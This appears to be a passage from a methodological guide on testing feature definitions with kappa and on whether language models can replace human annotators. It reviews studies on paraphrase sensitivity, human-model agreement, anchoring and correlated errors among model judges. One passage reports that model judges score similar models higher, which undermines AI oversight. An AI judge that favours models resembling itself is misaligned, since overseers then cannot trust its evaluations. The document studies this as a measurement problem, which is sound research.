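|---|---|
| Left out | 0.659 |
| Counted as "no" | 0.650 |
| Counted as a separate label | 0.48 |
| Counted as "yes" | 0.467 |

Beesetty reports every value except 0.48, which can be calculated from the published counts. A screen that allows "unclear" as an answer should use 0.48, and the definition would then fail at a cut-off of 0.6. Some of the difference may come from how willing the raters were to admit doubt. The first group could answer "not sure" but never did in 179 judgements.

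The exact values would also probably differ in another sample. Beesetty balanced this one using Sonnet 5's own labels, so suspected failures make up a larger share of it than of the full collection, and 61 of the 179 transcripts are in Bengali or Telugu. An earlier sample covering only six languages gave a kappa of 0.280 between Sonnet 5 and people. Each group had only one person per language, so a strict reader can't be distinguished from a difficult language, and Beesetty personally reviewed the Telugu transcripts in the first round. The contrast between the two prompts is more secure than the exact values, because Sonnet 5 labelled the same transcripts with both.

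### Revising a checklist

Researchers can also use disagreement to decide which definitions to rewrite. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) does this for GRoLTS, a checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. Its 21 yes-or-no questions record whether a paper reports important details of its method. Five language models applied the checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder that human experts had already rated.

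Kappa between the experts' labels and each model's labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.52. Van der Kuil and colleagues examined the questions with the most disagreement, consulted eight experts and revised the checklist. With the revised checklist, kappa on the same papers ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. When they added papers on educational achievement and adolescent delinquency, the overall range was 0.41 to 0.73, though the paper's text gives the upper end as 0.72.

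The revised questions had different faults. One asked whether a paper included information about the distribution of its variables. The models accepted basic descriptive statistics, while the experts expected evidence such as a test of whether the data followed a normal distribution. The question didn't mention this requirement, so the definition was vague. The new version gives such tests as examples.

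Another question was whether a paper reported the size of each group for every statistical model it tested. The wording was clear enough, but the language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for only some of the statistical models. Van der Kuil and colleagues split the question into one about the final statistical model and another about all of them. The second is as hard as the original, but adding an easier question can raise the checklist's overall kappa.

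The design does not isolate the effect of rewording, because the revision also removed four questions, including one on which the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. If a model and the experts agreed on 70% of answers across 21 questions, removing that question would raise the figure to 73% even if no other answers changed.

The experts also did not rate the 38 papers again. Van der Kuil and colleagues transferred the old labels to the new questions where possible, although some questions had changed in meaning. One original question was whether a paper reported entropy, a measure of how clearly people fall into separate groups, if the paper's goal was to classify people. The new question drops that condition, so an expert's old label may be wrong for it. This was one of three questions on which the stress disorder papers gave unusual results. The other two topics have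 no published kappa for the original checklist, so we can't compare their agreement before and after the revision.

Kappa rose for all five models, by 0.09 to 0.21, so the revision as a whole brought their answers closer to the experts' labels. Testing the wording alone would require the same people and models to apply both versions to new papers, with only the questions common to both versions compared. At least two people would have to label each paper, because higher agreement between a model and an expert doesn't show that people find the new wording clearer.

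### Changing the words but not the meaning

If a definition is clear, a paraphrase should produce nearly the same labels. Testing this takes only one rater, but the researcher also needs to know how much that rater's labels change when the wording stays the same.

In *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), four language models classified conditions from rules such as the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA by whether a fixed check could settle them or they required judgement. For example, a computer can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure is adequate. When Rhodes restated the definition of the two labels as a procedure, without changing its meaning, between 6.6% and 16.3% of each model's labels changed. Repeating the original wording months later changed only 0.6% to 2.8% of the labels for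 the three models whose versions had stayed the same.

These changes barely affected agreement between the models. The share of conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 59% for the AI Act and rose from 52% to 55% for FINRA. Many individual labels can therefore change while overall agreement stays about the same.

Rhodes also tested a much more detailed definition, with a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Disagreement fell to 34% for the AI Act and 32% for FINRA, which would look like a success in a reliability screen. But on the 71 conditions where the models went from disagreement to a unanimous answer, that answer matched the reference label only 57.7% of the time. In most of the errors, the models labelled a condition as requiring judgement when a fixed check would have been enough. A language model supplied the reference labels, so this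 accuracy figure is approximate.

The choice of worked examples made a large difference. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were also correct and left the rest unchanged, the accuracy of the newly unanimous answers was 75.9%. The models also reached agreement on a different set of conditions. Only 63% of the conditions settled by at least one version were settled by both.

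Definitions of units inside a neural network can also be sensitive to wording. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model describe what activates each unit and write three paraphrases of each description. The same model then scored how well each version matched the unit's behaviour on the same texts. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between units. A value of 1 means that paraphrasing made no difference. They tested units from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with four scoring methods:

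| Scoring method | Task for the language model | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the unit responds | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the unit | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Purity | Rate how clearly a text fits the description | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether marked words fit the description | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The same descriptions were fairly robust when the model had to recognise whole texts but not when it had to judge marked words. A researcher should therefore test a definition on the task it will be used for. Low values may partly reflect little variation in the units' true values, which lowers the intraclass correlation just as it lowers kappa. The high values may be inflated, as van der Ben and colleagues note, because the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases. A stable score also doesn't guarantee stable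 labels, since two wordings can be equally accurate but fail on different texts.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that automatic measures of similarity between descriptions stayed high even when the scores varied widely, so checking that two definitions look similar can't replace this test.

### When more than one label is defensible

Barbara Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that disagreement between raters can be information, whereas the comparisons so far treat it as a problem with a cause to find. Careful readers may interpret the same text differently, and several labels may be plausible. Keeping only the majority label discards this information, so Plank recommends preserving individual labels.

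*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on items for which a single rater would accept more than one label. If raters must choose only one, two who view an item the same way can still choose differently. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. Raters A and B, for example, disagreed on 30 responses under the uncertainty definition. If both would have accepted either answer for 20 of these, only the other 10 would be evidence that they understood the definition differently.

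Rhodes concludes that most of the disagreements between models were not legitimate in this sense. Rhodes argues that a rater with a considered interpretation should keep to it when an item is rephrased, and tested this by putting neutral wording around the conditions. GPT-4o changed its label for 44% of the conditions on which the models had disagreed and 7% of those on which they had been unanimous. The figures for Claude Opus were 33% and 5%, but Llama 3.1 did not follow this pattern, with 20% and 27%. Rhodes also argues that the models contradicted one another confidently when they should have hedged, but this is weaker evidence because the instructions did not allow hedging. Rhodes accepts that some conditions have no single correct label.

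Even if several labels are defensible, a feature used as a measurement needs a fixed rule. Suppose a researcher compares how often two language models express uncertainty, and one of them often begins its answers with "I think". If each model's responses go to a different rater, and only one rater counts that phrase as uncertainty, the comparison will partly measure the difference between the raters. The researcher can state in the definition whether the phrase counts, or replace the definition with two narrower ones. One might cover responses that contain a phrase such as "I think", and the other responses that tell the user the answer may be wrong.

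Another option is to measure the variation itself. The researcher could ask ten people whether each response sounds uncertain and record the share who say yes. The fixed rule then specifies who the readers are, how many are needed and what instructions they receive. This share can be reliable even if individual readers often disagree. If r is the reliability of one reader's labels, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers:

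reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

When r is 0.3, low enough that most screens would reject the definition, the average of ten readers' labels has a reliability of 0.81. The formula treats the readers as interchangeable, so the researcher should still keep the individual labels. If five of the ten readers say yes to a response, all ten may have found it hard to decide, or two groups may be interpreting the definition differently. In the second case, the same people will tend to say yes to similar responses.

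## Can a language model replace one of the human raters?

Ten readers per item are too expensive for most projects, and even two may be too expensive when there are hundreds of definitions to test. Researchers therefore often replace one human rater with a language model. They reason that if a person and the model reach the same kappa as two people do, the model behaves like another human rater and can replace one.

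The kappa between two people is the human–human baseline. Comparing it with the kappa between a person and a model is only fair under certain conditions:

- The people and the model label the same items, because kappa depends on how common the feature is and how many items are borderline.
- They follow the same instructions, since different instructions can lower kappa a great deal, as they did for Compositional Collapse.
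- They label independently, so that nobody sees another rater's answer first.
- They say yes about equally often. Otherwise the model can match the baseline and still produce a different count.
- The interval around the difference between the two kappas is narrow enough to exclude a gap that would matter to the study.

A language model's kappa with a human rater can exceed the baseline kappa between two human raters. Under the simple assumption that raters make independent errors, two people with a kappa of 0.28 each have a correlation of √0.28, or 0.53, with the truth. A language model that made no mistakes and assigned yes as often as they did would reach a kappa of 0.53 with either of them. A model that exceeds the baseline may be more accurate than the people, but it may also share some of their errors.

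### Fourteen political science studies

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people and 13 language models applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 published studies. Each study supplied one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, and 100 randomly chosen texts. The three people were the paper's authors, all doctoral students. They did not practise together or discuss difficult texts, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

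Krippendorff's alpha among the three ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The paper divides the studies into two equal groups by this figure:

| Studies | Average alpha among people | Average alpha between people and each model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

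The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model. The other twelve agreed with people less often on the concepts that also divided people. The paper concludes that their agreement with people is comparable to agreement among people. How well this holds depends on what counts as comparable, since the weakest of the twelve was 0.14 below the human figure in the first group.

Sorting the studies by human agreement also distorts the comparison. With only 100 texts, a concept can fall in the lower group because the three people happened to disagree more than usual. This lowers the human figure in the lower group and raises it in the higher one, and it probably affects the models' figures less. Averaging over all 14 studies avoids this problem and gives a human average of 0.45. The twelve models' averages must lie between 0.38 and 0.54.

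The baseline may be low, because the students had no training in these tasks. The paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably agree more often. GPT-5.5 also helped to draft the codebooks and was one of the 13 models tested, so the wording may have suited models better than people. To check the students' labels, the paper compares them with those of the original annotators for three studies and of subject experts for two. It finds no systematic sign that the students disagreed with these other raters more than with one another.

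Whether a model can replace a rater also depends on who the rater is. In the same paper, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts for one concept, and they agreed with the students less than the models did. A model might therefore reasonably replace a crowd worker but not a trained coder.

In a further experiment, the students rewrote the codebook for one of the least reliable concepts, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, and the students and the models labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. The students' gain is probably inflated, because they had written the new rules and already knew the texts. The models had no such advantage, so their closer agreement with the students is better evidence that the new wording helped. Two small models did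 worse with the longer instructions, which shows that a low human–model kappa can also occur because a model is too weak to follow a clear definition.

### Six features of rituals

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* reports less favourable results. Seven models labelled 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. For six features of synchronous behaviour, expert coders working in pairs had labelled each ritual independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The coders and the models received the same one-sentence definitions.

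The study scores each model against the settled labels with F1. For a yes-or-no feature, F1 has the same formula as positive agreement, which counts how often two raters match on "yes". The table therefore includes positive agreement between the coders:

| Feature | Human kappa | Mean kappa between models | Human positive agreement | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
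| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Other movement | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The gap between people and models is largest for singing, where kappa was 0.92 between humans and averaged 0.271 over the 21 pairs of models. Two of the seven models account for much of this gap. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, marked nearly every feature as present and had a kappa close to zero with every other model. Perplexity Sonar received only the ritual's name, culture and source, and had to search the web instead of reading the text. Without these two, the mean kappa between models over all six features rises from 0.23 to 0.42, still below the human mean of 0.57.

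The study concludes that the best model matched human reliability for dancing, because its F1 and the human kappa were both 0.79. But F1 is not corrected for chance, so the two figures are on different scales. The best model's F1 is lower than human positive agreement on singing, dancing and praying, the three features on which people agreed most, and slightly higher on the other three. The comparison favours the models, because they are scored against settled labels, which contain fewer slips than one coder's first attempt, and because the table shows the best of 18 combinations of model and prompt for each feature.

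Human kappa and model F1 correlated at 0.61, which the study interprets as evidence that human disagreement sets an approximate ceiling on model performance. The correlation covers 42 combinations of model and feature, but these include only six different human kappas. Averaging each feature's F1 over the models gives a correlation of 0.78, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.98. Prevalence may also explain part of the correlation, because both kappa and F1 tend to be lower for rare features. The coders marked singing and dancing in about a third of the texts and marching in only about 5%.

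The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why they reached different conclusions. The ritual study used long texts, with a median of 653 words, and short definitions, and its strongest models were older than those in the political science study. But both studies found large differences between features, so a model that can replace a person for one definition may not be able to for another. Checking this for every definition in a set of 300 would require two people to label items for all 300, which is the work the model was meant to save. A compromise is for two people to label items for a random sample of the definitions. The more the gap between human–human and human–model kappa varies across that sample, the riskier it is to rely on the model for the rest.

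### When the two kappas come from different items

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) compared human raters with a language model on car advertisements. A rater saw a phrase from an advertisement, such as "heated seats", and a list of about 16 features from that car's catalogue, and selected every feature the phrase referred to. They calculated kappa by treating each feature on the list as a yes-or-no decision. Kappa was 0.641 between two people and 0.682 between a person and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which suggests that the model agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with one another.

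However, the first kappa comes from 108 tasks that two people had both completed, and the second from a selected set of 1,301 records, so the mix of easy and hard tasks may differ. In the larger set, 78% of the tasks were simple ones where the person had selected one feature or none, and on these the model usually gave exactly the same answer. Exact agreement fell to 34% when the person had selected two or three features, and to 14% with four or more. Over the whole set it was 67%, compared with 52.5% between people on their 108 tasks. If only half of those 108 tasks were simple, the model's rates of agreement on simple and harder tasks would give exact agreement of 48% to 55% across all 108, about the same as between people.

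The kappa of 0.682 may also be too high because the researchers tried three versions of the model's prompt on the same 1,301 records and kept the one that best matched the human answers. Ventirozos and colleagues recognise the difference between the samples and claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator, but even this claim needs a comparison on shared items. The model later labelled all 5,440 records from the human stage, so the researchers could calculate its agreement with each person on the 108 tasks that two people completed.

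### How close is close enough?

An equivalence test between a model and a person requires evidence that any difference between their kappas is small. Researchers often argue instead that the two are equivalent because their kappas do not differ significantly. With few items, almost no difference is significant, so a smaller sample makes equivalence easier to claim.

Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable for the study. Suppose it is 0.1. The researcher calculates human–model kappa minus human–human kappa, with a 90% interval, which allows a 5% risk of error at each end. The two kappas are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. To replace a person, the model only has to be not much worse, so only the lower end of the interval has to be above −0.1. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

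In the car study, the difference is 0.041. If we treat the two samples as independent, the published intervals imply a 90% interval of about −0.04 to 0.12. The model would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1 but fail the two-sided version, because it might be better than a person by more than 0.1. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't correct for harder tasks in one sample or a prompt fitted to the other sample.

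When all the raters label the same items, a bootstrap can produce the interval if it calculates both kappas from each resampled set of items. A narrow interval needs many items. Suppose the raters agree on 82% of items in both comparisons and chance agreement is 0.5. If the two kappas varied independently, a model as good as a person would need about 730 items to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.1. On shared items the kappas tend to rise and fall together, so somewhat fewer may be enough. The 100 texts per concept in the political science study are too few to establish whether a model can replace a rater for any single concept.

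### Does the result carry over to new items?

Even a well-designed comparison applies only to items like those in the sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a language model evaluated medical text or other health-related output. Ten of these studies reported kappas between the model and human experts that ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. These kappas come from different tasks. To judge whether the model could replace an expert on one of them, we would also need the kappa between human raters on that task.

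In one of the ten studies, Claude Opus 4.6 judged medical concepts, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78. Kappa dropped to 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Some of the drop could come from a change in how often each label applied, but a researcher who tested only the original concepts would have missed the drop. A test of a feature definition should therefore include the kinds of items the model will judge later, such as responses from a new language model or texts with deliberate errors.

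A model's measured agreement also depends on how the human reference is defined. Li and colleagues describe a model that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of its judgements, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is an easy standard because each added expert gives the model another chance to match. If two experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches one of them.

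### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that compares the model with each person in turn. It needs at least three people who label the same items, and they consider 50 to 100 items sufficient. The test suits descriptions of units inside a neural network, where researchers want a model to judge which texts fit each of thousands of descriptions. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Chloe judge whether 100 texts fit the description "mentions of a legal deadline", and a model does the same:

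1. Leave Anna out, and use Ben and Chloe as the reference.
2. For each text, calculate the share of the reference raters who gave the same label as Anna, and the share who gave the same label as the model. If Ben and Chloe both say yes, Anna says no and the model says yes, Anna scores 0 and the model scores 1.
3. Count the share of texts on which the model scores at least as high as Anna, and the share on which she scores at least as high as the model. Ties count for both.
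4. Test whether Anna's share exceeds the model's by less than a margin, written ε. If the data support this, the model wins against Anna.
5. Repeat the steps with Ben and then Chloe left out, and correct for having run three tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The margin is there because a model is cheaper and faster than a person, so a slightly worse model may still be worth using. Calderon, Reichart and Dror suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This choice can decide the result. Suppose Anna does better than the model on 12 texts, the model does better on 8, and they tie on 80. Anna's share is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88. With a margin of 0.15, the p-value is about 0.008 before correction and the model is likely to win, but with a margin of 0.1 it is about 0.09 and the model doesn't win.

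The test has an advantage over comparing two kappas because it uses the same items for everyone and requires the researcher to state how much worse the model may be. But it can fail badly when a feature is rare. Suppose all three people mark the same 10 of 200 texts and the model labels every text no. Each person beats the model on those 10 texts and ties with it on the rest, so the difference is only 0.05. With a margin of 0.1, the model wins against all three people, although its kappa with each of them is 0 and the kappa between any two of them is 1. A sample with more positives, or a separate analysis of the texts that the reference raters marked yes, would reveal the problem.

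A model can also pass the test when the definition is unclear. If Anna, Ben and Chloe interpret "legal deadline" differently, they will often disagree with one another, and the model needs only to agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. Reports should therefore include the human–human kappa with the test result, so that readers can see how well the human raters agreed.

### The same kappa with more yeses

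A model can match the baseline with every person and still change the result of a study. Suppose that Anna and Ben each find uncertainty in 60 of 200 responses. They agree on 45 of these, and each marks 15 that the other does not. The model marks all 75 responses that either of them marked, plus 20 more:

| Pair | Yeses from each rater | Disagreements in each direction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
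| Anna and Ben | 60 and 60 | 15 and 15 | 0.64 |
| Anna and the model | 60 and 95 | 0 and 35 | 0.64 |
| Ben and the model | 60 and 95 | 0 and 35 | 0.64 |

All three kappas are equal, but Anna and Ben each find uncertainty in 30% of the responses and the model finds it in 47.5%. Anna and Ben's disagreements cancel out when we count the responses that express uncertainty, while the model's disagreements with them all raise the count because the model always says yes where the person says no. Scott's pi, which treats a difference in label frequencies as disagreement, falls only to 0.63. A researcher can detect the model's bias toward yes by comparing the number of yeses from each rater or counting the disagreements in each direction.

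The ritual study found biases of this kind. Its human coders seldom reported a feature that was absent, with an average false positive rate of 4%, but they missed 51% of the features that were present. Most of the models instead reported too many features. The human coders also differed from each other, and for five of the six features one coder reported significantly more cases than the other. A model's bias is therefore not automatically a reason to reject the model, because a clearer rule in the definition may remove the bias.

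### People who have seen the model's answer

All these comparisons assume that people label the data without seeing the model's labels. Many projects instead show people the model's label and ask them to correct it, which can change what they choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from a language model made people more confident but not faster. People adopted many of the suggestions, which shifted the distribution of their labels. Models appeared more accurate when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

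Human raters who see the model's labels can raise kappa by copying them, without becoming more accurate. Suppose two people and a model each label 90% of items correctly, their errors are independent, and the feature is present in half of the items. Every pair then has a kappa of 0.64. If each person instead copies the model's label on a random 40% of items, the kappa between a person and the model rises to 0.78. The kappa between the two people rises only to 0.70, because they don't always copy the label on the same items. The model now seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

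Human raters may also use a model without telling the researcher. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. If this happens in a reliability test, the human–model kappa partly measures agreement between two models. To discourage it, the political science comparison blocked copying and pasting for its crowd workers and added checks for automated answers.

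A researcher can limit these effects by collecting the human labels before anyone sees the model's output. If people must work from the model's labels to save time, some raters should label a random subset of items from scratch. This would have helped in the study of AI scientists by Ríos-García and colleagues, where experts only judged labels that a model had already assigned.

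## What does agreement between language models show?

Labelling even a random subset by hand becomes expensive when a study has hundreds of definitions, so some researchers compare only labels from language models. They use "agreement" for three comparisons: one model labels the same items twice with the same prompt, one model labels them with two prompts, or models from different developers each label them once.

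Suppose a model treats every polite "I think" as uncertainty, although the definition doesn't mention the phrase. It will probably do the same in a second run, and so agree with itself. A new prompt may change how it treats the phrase. A model from another developer may treat the phrase differently, so only comparing the two models resembles asking a second reader.

### The same model twice

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, had 14 models read 1,350 financial news articles and predict whether each would raise or lower the company's share price the next day. Each model labelled every article five times at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Most models gave the same label in all five runs for 88% to 98% of the articles (the abstract gives 90% to 98%). Two small DeepSeek models were less stable, at 76%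 and 86%.

When the same model runs twice on the same prompt and text with very little randomness, the second run almost repeats the first calculation. Agreement between the runs therefore measures the model's stability. If a word in the definition is vague, the model interprets it the same way each time, so the agreement doesn't reveal the vagueness. In this study, Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model was 0.85 to 0.99, but coefficients between different models were typically only a little above 0.7.

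Stable labels were not necessarily correct either. The models matched the news service's own labels, which came from keywords in headlines, on 76% to 88% of articles. When Megahed and colleagues checked the predictions against actual share prices, accuracy was about 50%. Share prices are hard to predict, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the models, but it shows that a model can give the same answer five times without being able to predict prices.

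Low repeat-run agreement is more informative, because it limits how well a model can agree with any other rater. If the random variation in different runs is independent, kappa between two models can't exceed √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are each model's kappa between its own repeat runs. For the two DeepSeek models, with values of about 0.85 and 0.93, the limit is 0.89. For most of the others it is above 0.9, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between models. Repeat runs are therefore an easy way to drop unstable features, as Madler did for *SlopShape*, before a second rater labels anything.

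### The same model with another prompt

Comparing labels from two prompts that contain the same definition tests whether the labels depend on incidental choices, such as the order of the answers or the format of the reply. If the prompts contain different definitions, low agreement is unsurprising, as with Claude Sonnet 5's two sets of instructions for Compositional Collapse. Even a paraphrase can change some labels, as in Rhodes's study.

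Some researchers count one model with two prompts as two raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges by giving each of five small models two prompts. Both prompts asked the model to choose the better of two responses, but one had it compare them directly and the other had it score them first. Errors were slightly less correlated between two prompts for the same model than between different models on the RewardBench dataset, by 0.08, but more correlated on UltraFeedback, by 0.19. Changing the prompt can therefore change the errors about as much as changing the model, but researchers can't assume that it will.

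### Kappa when raters make the same mistakes

The simple model from the section on chance assumed that raters make independent errors. To allow for shared errors, let C be the average covariance of the two raters' labels among items with the same true label. For yes-or-no labels, covariance is the share of items to which both raters say yes, minus the share expected if their labels were unrelated. C is therefore zero when errors are independent and positive when they tend to coincide. For raters with equal label frequencies and equal accuracy,

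kappa = [J²π(1−π) + C] / [q(1−q)]

The first term in the numerator comes from the raters' ability to detect the feature, and the second comes from the raters making the same mistakes. Kappa adds the two, and the raters' labels alone aren't enough to work out how large each one is.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses express uncertainty, and two models each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Each model correctly marks 120 of the 200 and wrongly marks 80 of the other 800, for a total of 200. J is 0.5, and both π(1−π) and q(1−q) are 0.16, so the first term is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. C can range from 0 if the models' errors are independent to 0.12 if they are identical. In the middle row, C is set to half its maximum both among responses with the feature and among those without it.

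| Errors | C | Responses both mark yes | Share of these that are correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 80 | 90% | 0.25 |
| Partly shared | 0.06 | 140 | 69% | 0.63 |
| Identical | 0.12 | 200 | 60% | 1.00 |

In every row, each model finds only 60% of the true cases. As kappa rises, a larger share of the yes labels the models agree on are wrong.

The partly shared errors produce a table with 140 shared yeses, 740 shared noes and 120 disagreements. Two models that each find 83% of true cases, have a specificity of 0.96 and make independent errors would produce the same table. Agreement coefficients are all calculated from these counts, so none can distinguish the two cases. The rule that a rater's correlation with the truth is the square root of kappa also fails, because it would give 0.79 for the partly shared case, where the actual correlation is 0.5.

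### Do models share errors in practice?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

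Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to unrelated readers. For a reliability screen, the cause of the agreement matters less than the agreement itself, because two models misled by the same phrase will agree whether or not they learned from the same data.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to applying a feature definition. They compared the models' ratings with ratings they had assigned by hand. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Mistakes in the human ratings may explain some of this correlation. If a person rated a résumé too low, every model that rated it correctly will seem to have rated it too high.

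More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Accuracy itself also raises agreement, because two models that are usually right will usually match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a similarity measure that allows for accuracy, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), but calculates expected agreement from accuracy instead of label frequencies. For a yes-or-no question and two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

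expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

In the earlier example of two raters who are each right on 90% of items and err independently, observed and expected agreement are both 82%, so CAPA is 0, although kappa is 0.64 when yes and no are equally common. If two equally accurate models agreed on 91% of items because they shared errors, CAPA would be 0.5 and kappa 0.82. With more than two options, CAPA treats different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probability that a model gives each option, so a model that is 51% sure of "yes" counts as similar to one that is 49% sure. But calculating CAPA requires the models' accuracy, so researchers can use it only on items with known answers.

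Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, without access to the correct answers, and found that the judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. When the items are model responses, two similar judges may therefore both overrate a third model that resembles them, which would raise their kappa and distort any comparison of that model with others.

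### Shared errors among newer models

Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. On 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, their average accuracy was 92%, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, their average accuracy was 71% and the error correlation was 0.60.

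We can estimate kappa from these figures with the formula above, where C is the error correlation × accuracy × error rate. If the judges have no preference for the first or second response, kappa on RewardBench is about 0.87, compared with 0.71 if their errors were independent. On the safety dataset, it is about 0.67, compared with 0.18. Three models that are wrong on 29% of items could therefore pass a cut-off of 0.6, mainly because they are wrong on the same items.

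Errors in the reference labels could exaggerate this effect. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that two judges are each truly right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Their measured accuracy would be 91%, and their errors would appear correlated at about 0.40, because both judges would usually be marked wrong where the label is wrong. On RewardBench, the average correlation between errors of frontier judges from different providers was 0.42. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the average correlation, but they tested this on the panel of small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels matter less.

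*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has a stronger reference, because 100 people had labelled each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those their answer differed from the human majority. On another 22 items, all nine models were wrong but didn't all choose the same wrong label. All nine were therefore wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

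On items that every model got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were answers of "contradiction", although people chose that label for only 16.5% of all items. The models may all apply "contradiction" more broadly than people do, and comparing the models only with each other would not reveal this.

Kohli converts the error correlation into an effective number of judges, k / [1 + (k − 1) × r], where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2 judges, and even an unlimited number of such models would count as only 1 / 0.39 = 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, though the comparison favours them because a human majority defined the correct answers.

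Models may also agree with one another against people because the definition is incomplete. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automated judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, across vendors and two kinds of judge. This could be due to shared training, or to people following conventions that the rubric doesn't state while every automated judge applies it literally. The data could not distinguish between these explanations. A researcher with a similar result could ask the human raters to explain their labels on items where the models all agree with one another but not with the raters, then add any missing rule to the definition.

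Some of the agreement between models does not depend on a written definition. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed raters five short texts, four of which activated the same unit inside a language model, and asked them to find the odd one out. Across 56 units, the accuracy scores of the four stronger models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with a person's. The person saw far fewer sets of texts for each unit than the models did, so noise in the person's scores could explain much of the difference.

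### Seven models that agreed

Agreement was very high when van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, had seven models classify bioassays, which are laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system. The models read a description of each test and chose one of five formats, such as "cell-based" or "biochemical". The prompt included an official definition of each format. Three databases, ChEMBL, PubChem and BARD, supplied reference labels:

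| Bioassays | Kappa between models | Reference labels | Accuracy of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,097 with ChEMBL labels | Above 0.9 for every pair | ChEMBL | 95–98% |
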